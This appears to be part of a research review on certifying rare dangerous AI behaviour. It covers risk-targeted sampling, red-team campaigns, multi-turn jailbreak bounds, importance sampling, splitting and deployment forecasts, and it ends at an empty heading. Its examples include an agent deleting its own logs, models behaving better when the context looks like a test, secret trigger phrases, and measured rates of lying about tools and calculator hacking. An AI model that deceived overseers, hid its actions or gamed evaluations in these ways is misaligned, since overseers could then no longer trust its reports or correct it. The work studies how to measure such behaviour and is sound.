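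Switzerland has been free of two viral cattle diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR) and enzootic bovine leucosis (EBL), since 1994, and surveys its herds every year to show it. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) calculated how many farms the survey could skip if it targeted high-risk ones and still reached the required 99% sensitivity at a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds.

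They listed possible risk factors from the literature and shortened the list with national experts. Five remained for IBR: sending cattle to summer pastures or shows, buying in more cattle than usual, importing cattle, being close to the border and having many farms nearby. Three remained for EBL. They then asked 15 experts to estimate the relative risks, showed them the median answers and let them revise their own. The most likely values ranged from 1.5 to 4.

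The survey design combined a random sample of farms with a targeted sample from the riskiest groups. For IBR, 1,158 random farms gave 90% sensitivity, and 83 targeted farms gave the same sensitivity on their own, so one targeted farm was worth about 14 random ones. The chance that both samples would miss the disease was 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

| Disease | Random sampling only | Random plus targeted | Saving in cost |
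|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 2,259 farms, €964,800 | 1,241 farms, €580,600 | 40% |
| EBL | 2,243 farms, €955,900 | 1,750 farms, €880,100 | 8% |

The saving for EBL was small because its risk factors were weaker, so the targeted part needed 600 farms. Each risky farm also had about 30 cattle to test instead of 20, and the total number of blood samples hardly fell. The same could happen with agents. If a long task with access to passwords costs 20 times as much to run as an ordinary one, targeting such tasks saves nothing at an adjusted risk of 20.

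Blickenstorfer and colleagues checked their IBR risk factors against a 2009 outbreak and found that all three infected farms had at least one. This is weak support, because about 60% of Swiss farms do, so three random farms would all have one about 22% of the time. But one of the infected farms had four factors, which is true of fewer than 1% of farms.

### When the assumed risk is wrong

Suppose the tester assumed a relative risk of 25, collected 1,485 clean runs in the risky 1% of contexts, and reported 95% sensitivity at an overall rate of one in 10,000. The table shows the actual sensitivity if the true relative risk is not 25.

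| True relative risk | Adjusted risk | Actual surveillance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.3 | 99.9% |
| 25 | 20.2 | 95% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3% |

The last row is possible if the "risky" contexts look so much like a test that the model behaves better in them.

The Swiss design protects against this, because the random part alone guarantees 90% confidence even if the experts' estimates are worthless. A tester who wants a 95% certificate with that same guarantee needs about 23,000 random runs and 344 targeted ones, which saves only 22% of the runs. If the random part has to guarantee only 50%, about 6,900 random and 1,140 targeted runs are enough. Developers who trust their relative risks less can therefore save fewer runs by using them.

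Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues (2011) studied such errors in *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance*, using data from the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Devon, England. If their risk model was right, testing 184 sheep farms would give 95% sensitivity, while random sampling would need 945. Targeting still did better than random sampling when the estimates were right for only 20% of farms. However, an almost random model could do worse than the usual random sample, because that sample comes from zones around known outbreaks, where the risk is already high.

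They also point out that a model can rank the farms correctly, and so identify the best ones to test, but still give the wrong sensitivity. The ranking is enough for a red team that wants to find a problem, but a certificate also depends on the sizes of the risks.

Relative risks are hard to estimate for a new behaviour. Di Piazza and colleagues could use surveillance data from 2010 to 2022 for the relative risks in Slovenia's scrapie testing. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a European report on a brain disease of deer, uses relative risks of both 2 and 5 in its calculation. If 5% of animals are high-risk and the design prevalence is 1%, a relative risk of 5 means that 4.2% of the high-risk animals would be infected, compared with 1.9% for a relative risk of 2. A developer could measure relative risks on an earlier version of the model or on a positive control, but the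 new model may fail in different places. The developer should at least repeat the calculation with a much lower value, as the deer report does.

Combining risk factors makes errors worse. A farm with three factors that each quadruple the risk counts as 64 times as risky if the factors act independently. The Swiss study did not account for dependence between factors. For an agent, long tasks and access to passwords may overlap so much that multiplying their relative risks counts the same danger twice.

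### Finding the risky cases during the test

A tester can also learn where the failures are as the test goes on. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this with school maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine problem templates to make about 100,000 versions of each, and gave them to three fairly small models. Failures clustered heavily; in a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

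The method first samples all versions evenly. It then shifts the sampling towards the names and numbers that appeared in failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. It uses importance sampling to correct the overall failure rate for this uneven sampling. Some of the final sample always comes from the original even distribution, in case the search has missed something.

The method's largest gain was on one template with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than even sampling for an equally precise estimate. Under the same settings, the next largest gain was 17-fold, and the median over 17 combinations of model and template was about 4.6-fold.

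Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers to the same question was wrong. Voting filters out one-off errors, and the errors that remain are easier to predict. When they reduced the vote from 16 answers to four, the gain fell from 156-fold to 1.06-fold. A test for dangerous behaviour can't use a majority vote, because an agent that deletes its logs once has failed even if it would have left them alone in the other 15 runs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting.

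The search also adjusts its sampling only after a round that produces failures, so a tester who never sees the behaviour ends up with an ordinary random sample. For combinations with no failures, Kim and colleagues used the usual exact limit, about five failures per million. Their method works well for measuring a rare failure that the tester can already produce, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence from a test that finds no failures.

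### A red-team campaign is one trial

In red teaming, a skilled attacker reads each answer before writing the next prompt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts this way has run one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. Counting each prompt as a trial would overstate the sample size a hundredfold. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

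This is less harsh than it sounds, because a longer or more skilful campaign has a better chance of success, and the calculation takes that into account. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

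In Kaur's main example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. Achieving the same reduction with clean benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the aim were to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A red team's success rate alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is.

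A campaign may succeed too often against acceptable models because the grader counts harmless answers as successes, or because almost any model would give the answer it is designed to elicit. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had the same problem, since they accused every benign model.

Kaur's probabilities are illustrative, and measuring real ones takes many campaigns. Suppose a team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against an unsafe control and one of ten against a safe one. At 95% confidence for each bound, q₁ could be as low as 61% and q₀ as high as 39%. At those limits, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only about 1.5, rather than nine. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models suitable as unsafe controls, but almost none publish how often their campaigns succeed against them.

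### Certified bounds over conversations

If the tester specifies exactly how an attacker chooses each message, including after a refusal, whole conversations become independent draws, so the ordinary formulas apply again. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, used this idea to bound the probability of a catastrophic answer, such as instructions for making a toxin. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related but milder questions and linked similar ones in a network.

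They then defined four ways of generating a conversation. The first picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. The second follows links between similar questions, and the third does the same but must end near the harmful goal. The fourth moves towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. For each goal and method, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers and calculated a 95% interval.

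DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result, a median interval of 72% to 94% on cybercrime with random questions and jailbreaks. Amazon's Nova Premier had the best, from zero to 7.1%. Fifty conversations without a catastrophic answer produce exactly this interval, so no model could have done better. An upper limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 such conversations for each goal and method. The study is strong evidence that some models were unsafe, but its sample is far too small to show that catastrophic answers are rare.

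The results also depended on the method of attack. On cybercrime, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 3% to 21% with random questions and jailbreaks, and 20% to 47% with the adaptive method. Against DeepSeek-R1, the random method was more successful than the adaptive one. A bound for one distribution therefore can't be used for another, and none of the four distributions covers an attacker who writes a question outside the set of 100.

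Longer conversations are harder to certify from results on single turns. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is 0.99^20, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens such bounds by dividing conversations into types, then bounding the risk within each type and the risk in moving between types.

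### Ordinary use and determined attackers

A behaviour's rarity in ordinary use does not imply that the model withstands someone trying to cause it, or vice versa. A model may never give weapons advice to ordinary users yet give it to anyone who knows the right trick. Experts may need weeks to make another model delete its logs, yet it may occasionally delete them while serving customers who never asked it to.

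A set of test prompts often supports a claim about ordinary use or a claim about attacks, but not both. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. This is hard to check, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

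A persistent attacker can be likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely works, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, just as it does for a tester. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the attacker's chance. At a rate of one in 1,000, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts. Limits on use and bans on suspicious accounts reduce the number of attempts, so they should be included in the evidence for resistance to attack, although they don't stop an agent from misbehaving unprompted.

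A claim of resistance should state how much effort the model withstood. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) measures risk by how long or complex a conversation has to be to produce harm. The easiest attack found so far gives only an upper limit on the effort needed, since somebody may find an easier one. Repeated campaigns can limit the estimated chance that another will succeed, but only loosely. If ten independent expert teams each spend 40 hours on a model and fail, the chance that the next such team succeeds could still be 26%.

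The overall rate of dangerous behaviour in deployment combines ordinary use and attacks. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, that 30% of attacks succeed, and that one ordinary conversation in ten million produces the behaviour. Attacks then account for about 97% of cases. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, attacks become both more common and more successful, and a rate certified the week before no longer holds, even though the model is unchanged.

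## Estimating rates too low to sample directly

Even when a model behaves safely, testers can measure how close it came to behaving dangerously. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, even if the model has never given it. Testers can also stop a run halfway and continue it a hundred times, or alter the model so that it fails more often. Direct sampling needs about three billion clean runs to show that a rate is below one in a billion (3/P\*). Researchers have used these methods to estimate some rates that low with tens of thousands of runs.

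### Importance sampling

Suppose a tester wants to know how often an agent deletes its logs in one particular context. *Importance sampling* starts with an altered version of the agent that deletes them often. The tester runs the altered version and gives each deletion a weight, which is the probability of that run under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(x). After n runs, the estimated rate is

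(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h(x) is 1 if the run contains a deletion and 0 if it does not. Replies from users and tools cancel out of the weight, provided that both versions would receive the same replies to the same messages.

For example, suppose the original agent deletes its logs in ten runs in a million, once with a delete command and nine times by overwriting the file. The altered version uses the command in 5% of runs and overwrites the file in 45%. The weight is 0.000001/0.05 for a run that uses the command and 0.000009/0.45 for one that overwrites the file, and both equal 0.00002. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 500 deletions, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the original agent's rate. The 95% interval extends about 6% either side. Direct sampling would need about 100 million runs for the same precision.

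Now suppose the altered version uses the delete command in half its runs but overwrites the file only once in 100,000. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 500 delete commands, each with a weight of 0.000002, and almost certainly no overwriting. The estimate is one in a million, again with a margin of 6%, but the true rate is ten times that.

This estimator is still *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. About one in 100 sets of 1,000 runs would include an overwriting, whose weight of 0.9 would raise that set's estimate to about one in 1,100. But a tester who runs only one set will very probably get a wrong answer that looks precise.

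Long answers make this worse, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If each token is 5% more likely under the original model than under the altered one, the weight is 2.7 after 20 tokens and about 17,000 after 200. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, which is a serious problem for agents whose tasks take many thousands of tokens.

### Making a model fail more often

In their work on tail risks, Angell and colleagues altered their models by *activation steering*. They calculated the difference between a model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the model's activity as it generated text. If the multiple was too large, the model would give harmful answers quite unlike the original's. They therefore tuned the multiple, blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched back to the original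 after a chosen number of tokens. They used 10% of the requests to choose one combination of these settings for each model.

Estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with the rates found by directly sampling 10,000 answers to each request. Even 500 steered answers, or 5% of the direct sample, were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked in a smaller test on flattery and invented facts, with 20 prompts for each. All the tests used single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering.

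The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer. With 10,000 direct answers, a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. The evidence therefore supports the method down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too low to confirm with that many answers.

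Steering also requires examples of the failure, which a tester may not have if the behaviour has never occurred. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by retraining the model to raise a substitute signal that exists even when no run fails. For log deletion, the signal could be the probability of a delete command at each step of the task. They also penalise the retrained model for moving away from the original. They adjust the penalty during training, because too small a penalty lets the model fail in only a few ways and too large a penalty leaves failures rare.

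A substitute that is too broad wastes runs on harmless behaviour. If it is too narrow, the altered model may rarely fail in the ways the substitute leaves out. For example, a signal based on delete commands would not help reveal overwriting.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular word appearing, such as "Sorceress" in the 50 tokens after "Once upon a time". Words are convenient because their true rate is easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary run, the tester records the probability that the word would come next, so every run helps measure the rate even if the word never appears. For the rarest words, this gave reference rates with standard errors of about 1%.

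For 60 words with rates between one in a billion and one in ten million on GPT-2, the method used 128 runs per estimate after training. On average, 95% of the estimates for a word were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 runs of 50 tokens, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Training each altered model took another 38,400 runs, but the method still needed hundreds of times less computation overall.

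The gains shrank for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times more efficient than direct sampling for the rarest combination, but less efficient for the other four. Log deletion is even more complicated because an agent can do it in many ways, and there is no comparable shortcut for calculating its true rate.

### Failures that the altered model misses

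Testers commonly check an importance sample by calculating its *effective sample size*, which is high when the weights are similar and low when a few dominate. The check doesn't reveal the problem in the example above, because the 500 delete commands all have the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high while whole groups of failures remain unobserved, and they use it only to guide training.

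Changing the case definition can create the same problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), a small model wrote stories and a classifier scored their toxicity. The method of Angell and colleagues, tuned to find very toxic stories, came within about 3% of the directly measured rate. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same stories, the method's estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had produced too few of the milder stories that now counted. A developer who widens a case definition after testing should build a new altered model.

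Testers can keep every weight at or below two by drawing half of the runs from the original model and calculating the weights for the combined sample. This limits how much a single run can change the estimate. But if the altered model never fails in a certain way, that failure can appear only in runs from the original model, and ruling it out takes as many of those runs as direct sampling would. Importance sampling therefore saves runs only if the tester assumes that the altered model covers the important ways of failing.

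### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

*Multilevel splitting* breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps without changing the model. The table uses invented probabilities to show how an agent might come to delete its log.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for files to remove | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Opens the folder that holds the logs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
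| Opens the log of its own actions | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lists the log as a file that could go | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Writes a command to delete it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Runs the command | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first step. The tester saves the state of each of these and continues it ten times, which gives 1,000 runs again. About 100 of those reach the second step, and so on. Multiplying the six observed shares gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after 6,000 partial runs. If all the copies behaved independently, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. It is larger in practice, because copies of the same run share a history.

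Splitting works only if runs pass through the steps before they fail. If the agent can also erase its log with a general clean-up script, without opening the log, the six steps miss those deletions, however many runs the tester adds. Testers usually replace the list of steps with a numerical score and set each threshold so that the top tenth of runs passes. The score then has to distinguish runs that are getting close to failure from runs that are not.

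Answer length is a ready-made score of this kind. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models give answers of 20,000 tokens or more, which waste computing power. They needed only the models' answers, not internal activity or token probabilities, so they could test commercial models. In each round, they kept the prompts that gave the longest answers and made small changes to them, instead of continuing the same answer.

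With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a tenth of prompts led to answers of at least 878 tokens, a hundredth to at least 1,719 and a thousandth to at least 8,118. About a third of the prompts in the last group led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the overall rate of such answers was about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the rate was about one in 76.

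Eshra and colleagues say that the results are for comparing models on the same set of prompts and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens that a mathematical procedure picked from a small model's vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. Picking the tokens with a different small model changed some rates by up to two orders of magnitude.

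The researchers also measured the rate by direct sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average of five splitting runs was within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates covered by those comparisons. Extending the method to log deletion would require a score for near misses, which is much harder to define than length.

### Splitting unfinished answers

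Liu and colleagues split a model's answers to a single fixed prompt while the model is still writing them. Their method pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose ten of 1,000 unfinished stories are turning violent, and together they represent 1% of the probability. The method might replace them with 500 copies that represent 0.002% each. The total is still 1%, so the final estimate is unbiased no matter how the method sorts the answers.

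The sorting greatly affects precision, however. Early in an answer, a toxicity score is a poor predictor of how the story will end, so the better versions of the method group answers first by the model's internal activity and later by score. On one prompt, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Sorting by score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling, and sorting at random gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

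Even the best version was imprecise. The reference rate was one in 80,000, based on about 13 toxic stories in a million. The method's estimates, each using 14,336 stories, averaged close to this rate, but their standard deviation was about one and a half times their average. One version's average over 40 estimates came within 1% of the reference rate, but this was largely luck, since neither number is accurate to within 20%.

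They also tested the method on requests for harmful help, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 answers per estimate. For disinformation, the direct rate was 2.6% and the method's estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would have been equally precise, since the behaviour was not rare. For illegal goods, the direct rate was 0.25% and the method's standard deviation was less than half of what direct sampling would give. The steering method of Angell and colleagues overestimated that rate by a factor of 2.3. Each result comes from only five repetitions.

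This approach has the practical advantage that all the text comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, they could reuse the same stories, and most versions of their method stayed within 3% of the direct rate.

### The first studies, and what counts as a good estimate

Work on this problem in language models began with random inputs and very simple failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial model, and estimated how often a given token would be ranked the most likely next token. They measured the true rates by running each model on more than four billion strings. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for strings that triggered the token, gave better estimates than extrapolating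 from the model's internal activity, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the estimates had been adjusted before scoring using the true rates, which a tester who needs an estimate does not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no string that triggered them.

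Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the same models and random strings, but worked on the models' internal activity instead of their text. They scored each state by how far the target token was behind the leading one, and tested the method on tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. On average, its estimates were closer to the truth than those of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, which were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But errors varied widely from token to token, with standard deviations across the methods of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of four to more than 1,000).

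The best method depended on how the researchers scored the errors. A scoring rule is *proper* if people get the best expected score by reporting their honest estimate. Parulekar and Liu designed a proper rule that still works when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat every other method on two of the three models and tied with the extrapolation method on the third. With a much heavier penalty for underestimates, the extrapolation method did best because its errors were mostly overestimates.

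A certifier should prefer the heavier penalty, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. But a method whose estimates are usually too high still doesn't provide an upper limit, because its estimate for the behaviour in question can be far too low. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety, partly because it may reach internal states that no text would produce.

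### Forecasting from the worst contexts

A developer who has tested a model on thousands of queries needs to predict how bad the worst of millions of new ones will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this using each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows the behaviour in response to that query. The largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so a tester can extend the trend to millions of queries.

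Suppose one query in ten has an elicitation probability above one in a million, one in 100 has one above one in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, one query in a million has a probability above one in ten. The forecast for a million queries is alarming, even though a test that tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not have elicited the behaviour. Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

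Their forecasts needed an elicitation probability for every test query. Measuring these by repeated sampling was expensive, so they often used the probability of one particular bad answer as a substitute. Angell and colleagues replaced the substitute with their importance-sampling estimates. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

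1 − F(τ)^n

If one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, a sample of 30,000 new queries has a 95% chance of including at least one such query.

This was tested on 309 harmful requests, each in 25 rewordings, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate. However, the split was random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The result shows that the forecasts extend to new wordings, but not that they extend to new kinds of request. The group being predicted was also only 2.3 times as large as the group used to make the predictions.

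Every forecast of this kind assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones and that the trend continues. A model with a secret trigger phrase could show a regular trend on ordinary queries, with no sign of what it does when somebody types the phrase. A forecast can also be too low because ordinary conditions change, for example when a new tool gives the agent an easier way to delete its logs.

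### A bound with a proof

None of these methods guarantees that the true rate is below the estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a lower bound on the true rate for a fixed prompt. The possible answers to the prompt form a tree, with a branch for every token that could come next. An algorithm searches the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true rate must be at least this total, since any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it. Unlike a 95% limit, this bound can't be wrong because of unlucky sampling. The search is guided by the model's internal activity, and if that guidance is poor, the bound is weaker but still valid.

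The proof assumes that the grader's verdicts are right and that harm is permanent, meaning that nothing the model adds to a harmful unfinished answer can make it harmless. The second assumption lets the algorithm stop at the first harmful token and count the whole branch as harmful. This is reasonable for log deletion, since restoring the log later doesn't undo the offence, but it fails if the grader flags half a sentence that turns out to be a warning.

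The lower and upper bounds are usually far apart. In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. The grader flagged any answer that contained one of three chemical names, so it would also have flagged a refusal that named one. A search of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about one in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no flagged answers, which gave an upper bound of 5.2%, about 120,000 times higher. For a similar question to Phi-4, one lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ and the upper bound was 26%.

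The upper limit is the Clopper-Pearson limit from direct sampling, which is loose here because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 short answers. Lowering it to the level of the lower bound would take nearly nine million clean answers. In principle, a tester could use the tree to get an upper bound that holds with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers instead. But to prove that the rate is below one in a million, the harmless answers on the list would have to account for more than 99.9999% of the total probability. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens.

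A lower bound can therefore refute a certificate but not support one. If a developer claimed that Llama gave a flagged answer to that prompt less than once in ten million tries, the bound of one in 2.4 million would disprove the claim. The harmful answers the search finds are also useful for retraining the model.

### Which estimates have passed a check

The table lists what each study varied and how the researchers checked the results.

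| Study | What varies | What counts as a failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one request | Harmful answers | Direct sampling, down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Toxic stories, harmful answers | Direct sampling, down to about 1 in 80,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Text after one prompt | Mostly particular words | Rates calculated from token probabilities, down to about 1 in a billion |
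| Parulekar and Liu | Random strings of tokens | A particular next token | Direct sampling, down to about 1 in a billion |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Very long or repetitive answers | Direct sampling in four settings |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Mostly particular words | Proof of the lower bound |

The checks at rates of one in a billion all concern words or tokens from small models. Even there, Parulekar and Liu's directly sampled rate is based on only about four events, so its standard error is about 48%. For behaviour that resembles a real safety failure, the lowest rates checked are around one in 10,000 to one in 80,000. A developer could measure those rates by direct sampling if the runs were cheap.

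Four of the six studies hold the context fixed, which limits what a tester can conclude from them about deployment. Their methods can measure a tiny failure rate within one context, but they do not help find the rare contexts where failures are common. Rewording a question may be enough to create such a context. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but would do so 19% of the time for the worst of 25 rewordings.

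The most practical combination is to draw contexts at random from real use and estimate the rate of the behaviour within each one. This gives more information about each context than a single run in which the behaviour doesn't appear. It also lets the developer rank contexts by risk, which is useful for targeted testing even if the estimated rates are wrong.

A high estimate is a good reason to withhold a certificate, because it comes with actual failures that people can read and whose probability under the original model they can calculate. A low estimate may mean only that the method missed the main way the model fails. A developer who has seen no failures in 300,000 random runs and has estimated the rate at one in a billion should therefore certify only that the rate is below one in 100,000, and publish the estimate separately with the assumptions behind it.

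## Evidence from real use

A limit of one in 100,000 from 300,000 clean random runs applies only to the mix of contexts that the tester sampled. To carry it over to another mix, the tester has to assume something about how far the two differ. Suppose that no context is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, except for a share u of deployment that the test left out altogether. Then

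deployment rate ≤ k × test rate + u

Each context in the test adds at most k times as much to the deployment rate as to the test rate, but the behaviour could occur every time in contexts the test left out. If k = 5 and the test left out no contexts (u = 0), the upper limit on the deployment rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000. If one deployment context in 1,000 involves a tool that the test lacked, the limit stays above one in 1,000 however many clean runs are added.

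Kaur calls the required link "distributional validity" and compares it to a rule about drug trials. A substitute measure, such as blood pressure, supports a claim about deaths only if it predicts deaths among the patients who will take the drug.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports a case in which test results did not reflect a change in real use. Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's regular test sets, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Neither GPT-5.2 nor its successor GPT-5.4 gave any unsafe answers to the set's prompts about extremism. In real use, however, the rate of replies that praised or helped extremist causes rose about fivefold, from 0.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

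### Replaying real conversations

Their alternative, *deployment simulation*, starts from conversations that people had with the current model. The researchers pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders count the known kinds in real traffic to test the forecast.

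Recent conversations should keep k close to one, but u is not zero. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Old conversations also can't show how people use a tool released with the new model.

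They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Altogether they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

For the kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one model whose outcomes the researchers had not seen, but the simulation was right about all four. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were about extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any model and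 so predicted no change. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right about 84% of changes of this size.

It predicted the rates themselves less well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The table shows selected results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

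| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These were eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and three of the nine whose rates changed less. Assuming no change works well for rates that barely change, but nobody knows before a release which rates those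 will be.

The test also provides little evidence about rare behaviour, because its scoring rule gives common behaviours far more weight. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its score about 70 times as much as its closer forecast for extremism improved it.

A second hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than Challenging Prompts, had more support. The simulation came closer for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also made these forecasts on 20 April 2026, about six weeks after the release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, though they had not yet looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release did not clearly beat either alternative.

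### The forecasts that were too low

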